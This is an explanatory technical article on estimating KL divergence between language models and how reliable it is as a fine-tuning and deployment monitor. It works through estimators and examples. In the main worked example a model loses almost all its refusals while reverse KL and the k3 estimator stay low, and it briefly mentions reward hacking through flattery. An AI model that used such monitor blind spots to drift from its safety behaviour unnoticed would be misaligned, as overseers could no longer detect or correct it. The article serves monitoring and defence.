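# How reliable are KL divergence estimates as safety signals when language models are fine-tuned and monitored?

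## What does the KL divergence between two language models measure, and why is it read as a safety signal?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced in 1951, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers of large language models compute it between two versions of a model, usually those before and after a round of training. They penalise it during training, plot it as training runs, and later use it to check that the model they serve is still the one they tested. They find a low value reassuring because, if the old model passed its safety tests and the new model's outputs have hardly changed, the new model seems about as safe as the old one.

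How much of that really follows depends, to begin with, on what the number averages and over which texts.

### Two models as two distributions

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce a response, the software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. A model and a prompt $x$ therefore define a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over complete responses $y$. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a model in this role a policy. They measure change against a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before fine-tuning.

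For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the new model from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm in this sum is the log-ratio of a response. It is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the new model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and a log-ratio of 0.69 nats means the response became twice as likely. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if both models give every response the same probability.

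Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The result depends heavily on which prompts they choose. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer, compares a base model with its safety-trained successor and reports a divergence that is high throughout the response on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. A divergence figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the prompts used to measure it.

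A useful property of the KL divergence, the chain rule, breaks the figure for whole responses into figures for single tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. We sample a response from the new model, measure the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and add up the results. Averaging these sums over many responses gives the sequence KL, which is the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses. The per-token KL is the divergence at one position, or its average over positions, so a long response can have a tiny per-token KL and a large sequence KL. The rule holds only if $y_{<t}$ is sampled from the model named first in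 the divergence.

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) say in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that practitioners use KL by default because its chain rule lets them work from next-token probabilities. They prefer the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event here is any set of responses, such as all those that refuse a request. If the TV on a prompt is 0.01, no behaviour's frequency on that prompt has changed by more than one percentage point, however the behaviour is defined. This is close to the ideal quantity for a safety reviewer, but TV has no chain rule and is harder to estimate.

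TV also stays between 0 and 1, whereas KL can be infinite. Suppose one service samples only from the 20 most likely tokens at each step and another samples from the 30 most likely. The second service can produce responses that the first never produces, so its KL divergence from the first is infinite, even if nobody would notice a difference in the text.

### Direction, and a lost refusal

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The version defined above, called reverse KL, averages over the new model's responses. Forward KL swaps the two models, averaging the log of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ over responses sampled from the reference model.

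For example, a reference model might refuse only half the time when given a prompt it should refuse. Fine-tuning might then remove almost all of the refusals without changing the relative probabilities among the refusing responses or among the complying ones.

| | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the fine-tuned model | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
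| Log-ratio, fine-tuned over reference | −13.12 | +0.69 |

The reverse KL weights the log-ratios by the fine-tuned model's probabilities. Compliance gets nearly all the weight and contributes 0.69, while the large log-ratio of a refusal gets a weight of only one in a million, so the total is about 0.69 nats. The forward KL weights by the reference model's probabilities and flips the signs of the log-ratios, which gives 0.5 × 13.12 − 0.5 × 0.69, or about 6.2 nats. If further training reduced the refusal probability to one in a trillion, the reverse KL would still be 0.69, but the forward KL would grow to about 13.1. The TV is 0.5 in both cases.

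*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, explains that reverse KL penalises a policy for producing what the reference model rarely produces, but not for failing to produce what the reference model does. The fine-tuned model in the example only does more of something that the reference model already did half the time. If a response type had instead risen from one in a million to one in two, the reverse KL would have been 6.2 and the forward KL 0.69. Reverse KL therefore registers new behaviours fairly well but lost ones poorly. Standard training uses reverse KL, so the loss of refusals, which is a safety concern, may register poorly.

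### What developers use the number for

The penalty came first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs or small groups of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the policy to score well with the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave the last step what is still its usual form. Training maximises

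$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $r$ is the reward, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

Nobody can compute the KL term in this formula exactly because, as Amini and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many possible responses. Limiting their length hardly helps. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 models write continuations of just 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows some $10^{113}$ different continuations. They therefore sampled responses and subtracted β times each response's log-ratio from its reward, which on average gives the same penalty. Every sequence KL that a developer reports for a model of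 this kind is likewise an estimate from samples.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty, which are narrower than the purposes for which people now use KL divergence. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their tasks on writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the human raters were judging only style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the first two reasons. Keeping a policy near text that the reward model can judge doesn't guarantee how often the model will refuse a dangerous request.

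A fixed β also doesn't determine the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer the KL towards a target. One target was 8 nats for a 24-token continuation. The lost refusal accounts for a divergence of 0.69 nats on its prompt, less than a tenth of that target.

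The objective has had several names, including "conservative fine-tuning", which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces to work from 2017. It remains standard, although some recent methods for training on tasks with checkable answers drop the penalty to allow larger shifts (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

With or without a penalty, developers can plot the divergence as training proceeds. The *Training FAQ* for Hugging Face's widely used training library TRL recommends watching two numbers first, the mean reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. For a model fine-tuned in successive rounds, *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) mainly measures stability by the KL divergence of each checkpoint's next-token distribution from the base model's, averaged over a fixed set of examples.

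*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes failures that practitioners hope to catch by monitoring KL divergence. In what Verma calls reference drift, the reward climbs steadily and the run looks like a success, but the KL divergence from the reference model also climbs without limit and performance on held-out tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. In another failure, the policy earns reward for repetitive nonsense while the KL rises. These cases justify treating a steep rise as an alarm. They provide much less evidence about what a flat KL means, because failures that came with a rising KL don't show how often training fails without one.

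After training, the question becomes whether the model is still the same one, rather than how far it has moved. A deployed model can change through further fine-tuning, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists all of these among the changes a user might want to detect. Price and colleagues stress that even identical weights can produce noticeably different output distributions on different serving software. Users mostly don't find out about these changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) observe that customers expect a served model to stay the same, but existing audits cost too much to run regularly.

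*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial inference services, publishes a grade for each service based on KL divergence. It compares the service's output distributions with those of the developer's own service on 1,024 fixed prompts, using a symmetrised KL that combines both directions, and rescales the result so that 100 means no divergence. It labels a service "faithful" if it scores 99.5 or more, and classes it as drifted from 95 up to 99.5 and as quantised or modified below 95.

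### From a reading to a claim about behaviour

KL divergence has a sound basis as a safety signal, because if it is exactly zero on a prompt, the two models give every response the same probability, and every behaviour on that prompt is as frequent as before. A small nonzero divergence does not guarantee this, although KL is sometimes described as if it measured behaviour itself. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls the forward KL on general prompts "behavioral drift" and sets a limit on it before training starts. The paper still judges the resulting models by their performance on tasks, though, and argues that among updates with equal drift, the direction of the update determines how well the model does. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) objects that KL adds up all changes without regard to their meaning, so a policy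 can, for example, take on a flattering tone with very little increase in KL.

Several separate steps lie between a logged KL value and a claim about safety, and a recent experiment shows where each can fail. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, refuse harmful requests more often. One of their training methods was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, with a KL penalty towards the starting model. The system prompt used during training included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The logged per-token KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats throughout. Concluding from this reading that the model had stayed as safe as before in ordinary chat would require an assumption at each step.

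To read the estimate as a safety signal, one must first assume that it matches the true divergence on the training prompts. Latif and colleagues say that their estimate may not. Their software sampled responses with settings that favour likely tokens but computed the log-ratios from the unadjusted probabilities, so the logged figure is a biased estimate of the divergence.

The result would also have to hold beyond the measured prompts, for the prompts that matter. The penalty applied to conversations that included the safety instruction, but ordinary users chat without it. Latif and colleagues conclude that the small KL values they measured do not bound the change in the rate of unsafe responses in plain chat. Drawing more samples from the same prompts would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show how the model behaves without the instruction.

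The unsafe rate in plain chat barely changed after the GRPO training. On 200 harmful test prompts with eight responses each, a judge model marked 15.4% of responses unsafe before training and 15.3% after. The model solved 176 of 200 mathematics problems after training, down from 186. This drop was of borderline statistical significance, and much of it came from responses that never reached a final answer. An observer who took the low KL to mean "still about as safe" would have been right, but the low KL alone was not sufficient grounds for that conclusion.

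The remaining step, inferring behaviour from divergence, can fail even when the others hold. In the lost-refusal example, the divergence is known exactly and the choice of prompt is not in doubt. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the rate of any behaviour can change at a given KL, but at 0.69 nats the limit is loose enough to allow a refusal rate to fall from one half to one in a million.

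## How is the divergence estimated from samples, and how accurate are the estimators?

An estimator is a rule for calculating a KL figure from sampled responses. It is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals the true divergence, and its variance measures how much the figure differs between repetitions. A developer reading a training log sees only one repetition, so even an unbiased estimator can give them a wrong figure almost every time. One of the most widely used estimators does this when a model loses a behaviour.

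### From the log-ratio to k1, k2 and k3

The three common estimators come from a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020). Schulman assumed that we can compute the probability of any sampled response under both models but cannot sum over all responses. He also noted that storing only these probabilities keeps the code simple when KL is just a diagnostic.

Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of a sampled response, and let $r = e^{-\ell}$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the new model. The first estimator, k1, is $\ell$, which is unbiased because the KL divergence is defined as the average log-ratio.

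The k1 estimator is noisy. If two models are close, about half of the sampled responses have become slightly less likely and have a negative log-ratio. The KL is the small average left after the positive and negative log-ratios mostly cancel. For close models, the standard deviation of $\ell$ is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which shrinks much more slowly than the KL. Schulman tested this with two normal distributions in place of language models. With means 0.1 apart and standard deviations of 1, the true KL is 0.005 nats and the standard deviation of k1 is 20 times as large. An average of 100 such samples is negative about 31% of the time, although a KL divergence can't be negative.

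One way to reduce noise is to add a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and tends to be high when the estimate is low. Schulman used $r - 1$. Its average is zero because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 1.$$

Therefore, $\ell + \lambda(r-1)$ is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ that minimises the variance is hard to compute, so Schulman chose $\lambda = 1$, which gives k3 $= \ell + r - 1$. k3 is never negative, since $\log r \le r - 1$ for every positive $r$.

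The remaining estimator, k2, is $\tfrac12 \ell^2$. Expanding k3 in powers of $\ell$ gives $\tfrac12\ell^2 - \tfrac16\ell^3 + \dots$, so k2 is the leading term of k3 and has nearly the same average when the log-ratios are small. Like k3, k2 is never negative, but it is biased.

| | Formula | Can be negative | Bias | Standard deviation ÷ true KL, at KL = 0.005 | The same, at KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
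| k1 | $\ell$ | yes | none | 20 | 2 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12\ell^2$ | no | 0.2% at KL = 0.005, 25% at 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| k3 | $\ell + r - 1$ | no | none | 1.42 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005, getting the standard error down to 10% of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a similar advantage in a small simulation, where k2 and k3 had lower mean squared error than k1 when samples were few. With results like these, k3 looks like the obvious choice, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), GRPO and many other training methods use it. (Whether its gradient is also right is a separate matter, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that it isn't.)

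### Where k3 breaks down

The case for k3 depends on the average of $r$ being 1, which can fail in two ways. First, the new model may give zero probability to some responses that the reference model can produce, for example when sampling cuts off unlikely tokens. The sum above leaves these responses out, so the average of $r$ falls below 1 by their total reference probability, and k3 is too low on average by the same amount.

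The samples must also come from the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement-learning library, k3 computed on tokens from any other source stays non-negative but no longer estimates either direction of the KL. Latif and colleagues' training software broke this condition by sampling with one set of probabilities and scoring with another.

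Even when both conditions hold, the variance can be enormous. Amini and colleagues proved that the covariance between k1 and the control variate is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. From this we get, for a single sample,

$$\mathrm{Var}(k3) = \mathrm{Var}(k1) + \chi^2 - 2\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^2}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

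The quantity $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the reference model from the new one, and also the variance of $r$. Its formula divides by the new model's probability, so it becomes very large when the new model almost never produces an output that the reference model produced often.

The control variate reduces variance only while $\chi^2$ is less than twice the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. For normal distributions like Schulman's, that means a KL below about 0.63 nats. His harder test, at 0.5 nats, was just inside this range. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the KL is 2 nats, and the standard deviation is 7.0 for k3 but 2.0 for k1. RLHF runs often reach several nats.

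The variance can also be infinite when the KL is modest. Suppose a reference model ends its response with probability 1/4 after each token, and a fine-tuned model ends with probability 1/2 but is otherwise identical. The KL is only 0.29 nats, but the probability of a response falls so much faster with length under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model that the sum in $\chi^2$ diverges. Real systems cap response length, which makes the variance finite but not necessarily small.

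The problem is worst for whole responses, because $r$ is then the exponential of a sum over all tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) rejects k3 for this reason. In its Sudoku experiment, training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward among the three estimators.

### The lost refusal, estimated

In the earlier example, the model's refusal rate on a prompt fell from one half to one in a million, and the true KL is 0.69 nats. If a developer samples 1,000 responses, the batch will contain no refusals about 999 times out of 1,000. Every response in such a batch complies, with a log-ratio of 0.69 and an $r$ of 0.5.

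| Estimator | Batch with no refusal (999 in 1,000) | Batch with one refusal (about 1 in 1,000) | Average over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 500 | 0.69 |

In a typical batch, which contains no refusals, k1 correctly gives 0.69, while k3 gives 0.69 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.19. A single refusal, with an $r$ of 500,000, raises the batch average of k3 to about 500. These rare high values make k3 unbiased, but nobody monitoring a model will average over enough batches to benefit from them.

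In the typical batch, all 1,000 values of k3 are identical, so their standard deviation and the usual error bar are both zero, while the true standard deviation of a single k3 value is about 500 nats. The optimal $\lambda$ in this example would have been about 0.00003, so k1 needed almost no adjustment.

The relative error is larger for rarer behaviours. Suppose the reference model refuses a fraction $b$ of the time and the new model practically never does. The true KL is $-\log(1-b)$, or roughly $b$ when $b$ is small. In a batch without refusals, k3 gives $-\log(1-b) - b$, which is roughly $b^2/2$. If the reference model refused 1% of the time, the KL is 0.01 nats and k3 gives 0.00005, which is too low by a factor of 200. This makes k3 a poor guard against lost refusals, because its estimate is far too low when the model stops refusing.

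A developer can check how much of the reference model's behaviour a batch failed to reach by logging both k1 and k3, which takes little extra computation. On any batch, k3 minus k1 equals the average of $r$, minus 1. In the lost-refusal example, the average of $r$ is 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability that the reference model gave to refusing. An average well below 1 means that k3 is too low, but it doesn't identify the missing behaviour, which could be harmless, such as a discarded writing style.

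### Averaging over the next token exactly

k1 wastes information, because at each position it uses only the probability of the token that the software drew. Amini and colleagues use the probabilities of all possible next tokens, through a classical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity by its average given part of the outcome.

Begin with the log-ratio of a response as a sum over its tokens:

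$$\ell = \sum_t \ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, comparing the probabilities that the two models give it after the same earlier tokens.

Now take the term at position $t$, hold the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ fixed, and average the term over every token that could have come next, weighted by the new model's probabilities. The result is the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position, a finite sum that a computer can evaluate. Doing this at every position gives the Rao-Blackwellised estimator:

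$$k_{\text{RB}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

By the chain rule, the expected value of this sum over sampled responses is the sequence KL, so the estimator is unbiased. It is never negative because each term is a KL divergence. It still varies from one sampled response to another, because it averages only over the choice of each next token.

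The estimator adds little computation. Producing the next-token probabilities for $M$ responses of $N$ tokens takes on the order of $MNdV$ operations in the model's final layer, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the width of the model. The additional sums take about $MNV$ operations. The estimator requires the full next-token probabilities of both models, so anyone who sees only text cannot use it.

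Does it always have lower variance than k1? For a single token the answer is yes. If $X$ is the log-ratio of that token, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid y_{<t}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid y_{<t})\big],$$

and Rao-Blackwellisation keeps the first part and removes the second, which can't be negative. Amini and colleagues published a theorem extending this guarantee to the whole sum. The theorem is wrong in general, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, showed with a counterexample. Two of the original authors, Vieira and Cotterell, are among them.

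In the counterexample, the new model writes "ax" or "bx", each half the time. The reference model writes each of these a quarter of the time and "bz" the other half. Both of the new model's responses are twice as likely as under the reference model, so k1 equals the exact divergence, log 2 or 0.69, on every sample. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator adds 0.14 for the first position to either 0 (after "a") or 1.10 (after "b"). Its estimate is therefore 0.14 or 1.24, which is correct on average but wrong on every individual sample.

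What happened is that the log-ratios of the two tokens were offsetting each other. Averaging out the first one removed half of a pair that cancelled. In general, if $D = k1 - k_{\text{RB}}$ is the noise that the averaging removes, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(k1) = \mathrm{Var}(k_{\text{RB}}) + \mathrm{Var}(D) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(k_{\text{RB}}, D).$$

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator is the noisier of the two only if the covariance is below $-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(D)$. The faulty proof omits this covariance near its end, where it replaces several separately drawn responses with a single one.

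Re and colleagues also propose a fix that uses the difference $D$ as a control variate. Because $D$ averages zero, $k1 - \alpha D$ is unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives k1, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the Rao-Blackwellised estimator. At the best $\alpha$, the variance is never higher than that of k1. Developers have to fit $\alpha$ on separate samples, because fitting and applying it on the same ones can introduce bias.

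### Measurements on real models

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews. They tuned it towards positive reviews with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each prompt from the tuned model.

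Their published deviations are easy to misread. For $M = 1$, they sampled one response per prompt, aggregated the resulting estimates over the 512 prompts, and repeated this 4,000 times. The figure after the ± is the spread of those 4,000 aggregates, each based on 512 responses. Re and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own tuned model and reported the spread for a single prompt, which is far larger.

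| Estimator | Amini and colleagues, one response for each of 512 prompts | Amini and colleagues, ten responses for each | Re and colleagues, mean | Re and colleagues, standard deviation for one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 | 6.69 | 2.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellised, fitted α | – | – | 6.69 | 1.90 |

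The two sets of deviations agree reasonably well after adjusting for aggregation, since 3.32 divided by the square root of 512 is 0.15. A k1 estimate from a single response to one prompt is typically off by about half of the true value.

k3 did badly in both experiments. In the original one it was still 0.48 nats too low after two million responses. Amini and colleagues put this bias down to numerical instability in computing $r$. They traced the high variance to negative reviews, which the reference model wrote readily and the tuned model hardly ever wrote. The negative review plays the same part here as the refusal in the earlier example, and it could explain much of the bias too. Since k3 minus k1 is the average of $r$ minus 1, a gap of −0.48 means that $r$ averaged only 0.52 over the whole experiment. Too few negative reviews in the sample would produce this shortfall without any numerical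 error.

When Amini and colleagues fitted $\lambda$ on 1,000 samples instead of setting it to 1, the bias disappeared, but the deviation was 0.16. This was no better than k1's, so the control variate gave no improvement over k1 on these models.

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator did help. In the repeat experiment its variance was 38% of k1's, so it was as precise as k1 with 2.6 times as many samples. How much it helps depends on the models, as further tests by Re and colleagues show. They took 512 prompts per comparison and responses of up to 256 tokens:

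| New model and reference model | Variance relative to k1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 tuned for positive reviews, and before tuning | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3 (8 billion parameters) after DPO, and before | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) after three rounds of preference training, and before | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2 after one round of preference training, and after the previous round | 0.06–0.11 |

The gains were largest for the closest models. Between successive rounds of Gemma-2 training, k1 would need 9 to 17 times as many samples to match the estimator. This helps with drift monitoring, which usually compares close models, where k1 is noisiest.

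Across all comparisons, k1 had lower variance than the Rao-Blackwellised estimator on 1.5% of prompts, but for Tülu-3 the share was 12.3%. The theorem therefore fails for real language models as well as for two-token languages. On the prompts where the Rao-Blackwellised estimator did worse, its median variance was only 13% higher than k1's, and fitting $\alpha$ brought the median to just below k1's.

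### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Computing the exact next-token sum takes extra memory during training. Current models have vocabularies of roughly 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. At four bytes per number, storing the probabilities for one 1,000-token response takes at least 520 megabytes for each model.

*Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, ACL 2026) reduces this by summing over only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, which usually hold most of the probability. The method, called TIKE, also reweights the samples when a slightly older version of the policy produced them, as commonly happens in GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that TIKE closely follows the exact Rao-Blackwellised estimator with almost no variance, and that models trained with it consistently did better than those trained with the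 sampled estimators.

Leaving out the tail biases the estimate, and more samples don't remove the bias. The missing part is $\sum \pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the omitted tokens, which can be positive or negative. If those tokens together hold 1% of the new model's probability and each has become ten times as likely as before, the truncated sum misses 0.023 nats at that position. Over 500 such positions, the response's total would be off by 11.5 nats.

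*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) removes the bias by drawing one extra token at each position from the tail, the tokens outside the top $k$. It multiplies that token's log-ratio by the tail's total probability and adds the result to the exact sum over the top $k$, which makes the estimate unbiased for every $k$. With $k = 32$, the estimate needs several thousand times less memory than the exact sum over the full vocabulary.

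The tail term made little difference in their experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using the forward KL as the penalty and $k = 32$. The model's average score over seven question sets was 42.3% with the tail term and 42.2% without it. But these scores only measure how well the trained model performs. A penalty that leaves out rare tokens can still produce a good model, but those tokens may be the ones a monitor needs to detect. A monitor also has less reason to truncate, because it doesn't need gradients. It can compute the full sum at one position, add it to the running total and discard the probabilities before moving to the next position.

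### An estimator and an error bar for a monitor

A developer who can read the next-token probabilities of both models should use the Rao-Blackwellised estimator over the full vocabulary, because it doesn't miss lost behaviours as k3 does. If the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, the estimator gives 0.69 in the lost-refusal example from a single response. If the lost refusals had a base rate of 1%, it gives 0.01, whereas k3 gives almost zero and ordinary changes in wording can easily hide the signal in k1. The same stored probabilities also give the forward KL of the first token, which is 6.2 nats in the original example and much harder to overlook.

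If only the probabilities of the sampled tokens are available, the best estimator depends on which models are being compared. For two copies of what should be the same model, k3 is far more precise than k1, provided that $r$ averages close to 1. For a fine-tuned model whose divergence is several nats, k1 is safer. In both cases, the average of $r$ is worth reporting with the estimate. k2 is a poor estimator because it can be biased in either direction. It was 25% too high in Schulman's second test and 65% too low in the lost-refusal example.

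The error bar should reflect the fact that responses to the same prompt belong together. Let $\hat K_i$ be the average estimate for prompt $i$, with $P$ prompts in all. If the prompts are a random sample of the traffic that matters, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \hat K_1, \dots, \hat K_P}{\sqrt{P}}.$$

This accounts for random variation in both the prompts and the responses. An alternative that makes fewer assumptions is the prompt-cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts, with all their responses, many times and takes the range that contains 95% of the resulting averages. Re and colleagues used it for the intervals in their gradient experiments.

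Treating every response as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose there are 512 prompts with ten responses each, k1 has the standard deviation of 3.32 nats from the repeat experiment, and the true divergence varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats. Treating the 5,120 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.06, but the correct value is 0.14. Switching to the Rao-Blackwellised estimator would barely reduce the correct standard error, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the prompts. Adding prompts would then help more than adding responses or improving the estimator.

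If a claim concerns only a fixed set of test prompts, the estimate's sampling error comes only from variation between responses to each prompt. The deviations that Amini and colleagues published measure only this variation. A report should state whether its error estimate also includes variation between prompts, along with the estimator, the numbers of prompts and responses, and the sampling settings.

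Neither kind of interval accounts for responses that never appeared in the sample. Resampling a batch of 1,000 compliant answers produces only compliant answers, so the interval around k3's estimate of 0.19 would have zero width. The average of $r$, at 0.5, would be the only logged figure to show that responses were missing.

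## Should divergence be measured per token or over the whole response?

The chain rule splits the KL divergence of a whole response into thousands of per-token values. Developers add these up, average them over positions, or use the value at one chosen position. With any of these methods, very different changes in behaviour can produce the same figure, so the figure alone may not show what changed.

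Suppose a model writes 2,000-token responses and chooses between a formal and an informal wording at every token. The reference model picks each half the time. One fine-tuned model picks the informal wording 52.2% of the time, so its per-token KL is 0.001 nats at every position. Another fine-tuned model keeps the reference model's wording except that it always opens with a compliant phrase that the reference model used only 13.5% of the time. Its per-token KL is 2 nats at the first token and zero afterwards.

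| | Slightly more informal throughout | Always opens with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence KL | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| Average per-token KL | 0.001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| Largest per-token KL | 0.001 nats | 2 nats |
| Largest change in a next-token probability | 2.2 percentage points | 86.5 percentage points |

If the reference model's other openings were refusals, the second model has stopped refusing this prompt. The first model's change is less alarming but not negligible. The expected number of informal wordings rises from 1,000 to 1,045, and the share of responses with more than 1,022 of them rises from about 16% to 84%. A tiny per-token KL can therefore accompany a large change in anything that builds up over a response, such as its tone. Both changes show up in the summed KL, but only the largest per-token value distinguishes them.

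### Response length

Sequence KL grows with response length, so figures from different settings are hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for 24 tokens is 0.33 nats per token. Latif and colleagues logged a per-token KL below 0.0019 nats, about 175 times smaller. But at 0.0019 nats per token, a 4,000-token response would have a total KL of 7.6 nats, close to the 8-nat target.

Averaging over positions has the opposite problem. If the model that always complies learns to add another 2,000 tokens of ordinary text to its responses, its average falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 nats, even though its opening differs from the reference as much as before. Judged by the average, the model would appear to be moving back towards the reference.

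Per-token divergence can also be averaged in two ways. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 1,900, and each has a total divergence of 2 nats. Dividing the combined total by the number of tokens gives 0.002 nats per token. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives 0.0105, about five times as much, because the short response then counts as much as the long one.

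It is fairer to compare models over the same number of tokens. By the chain rule, the expected sum of the first 500 per-token values equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the first 500 tokens. Responses that end earlier contribute zero after their last token. Plotting the running total against token position also shows whether the divergence comes from a few tokens or accumulates steadily.

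### Two versions of k3

Training code usually estimates the sequence KL by adding up per-token estimates, as *A Comedy of Estimators* describes. For k1 this changes nothing, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. For k3 it makes a large difference. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$ given the tokens before it, and let $r_t = e^{-\ell_t}$. The two versions are

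$$k3_{\text{tokens}} = \sum_t (\ell_t + r_t - 1), \qquad k3_{\text{response}} = \sum_t \ell_t + \prod_t r_t - 1.$$

Both estimates are unbiased under the conditions given earlier, but the whole-response estimate varies far more because it uses a product of 2,000 ratios rather than a sum. For the slightly informal model, the single-response standard deviation is about 7 nats for k3 on the whole response, 2 nats for k1, and 0.003 nats for k3 summed over tokens. The last is small because every token contributes nearly the same amount, whichever wording the model generates.

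k3 is still insensitive to lost behaviours when it is summed over tokens. For the model that always complies, only the first token affects the estimate, so k3 gives 1.14 nats instead of 2 whether it is summed over tokens or computed on the whole response.

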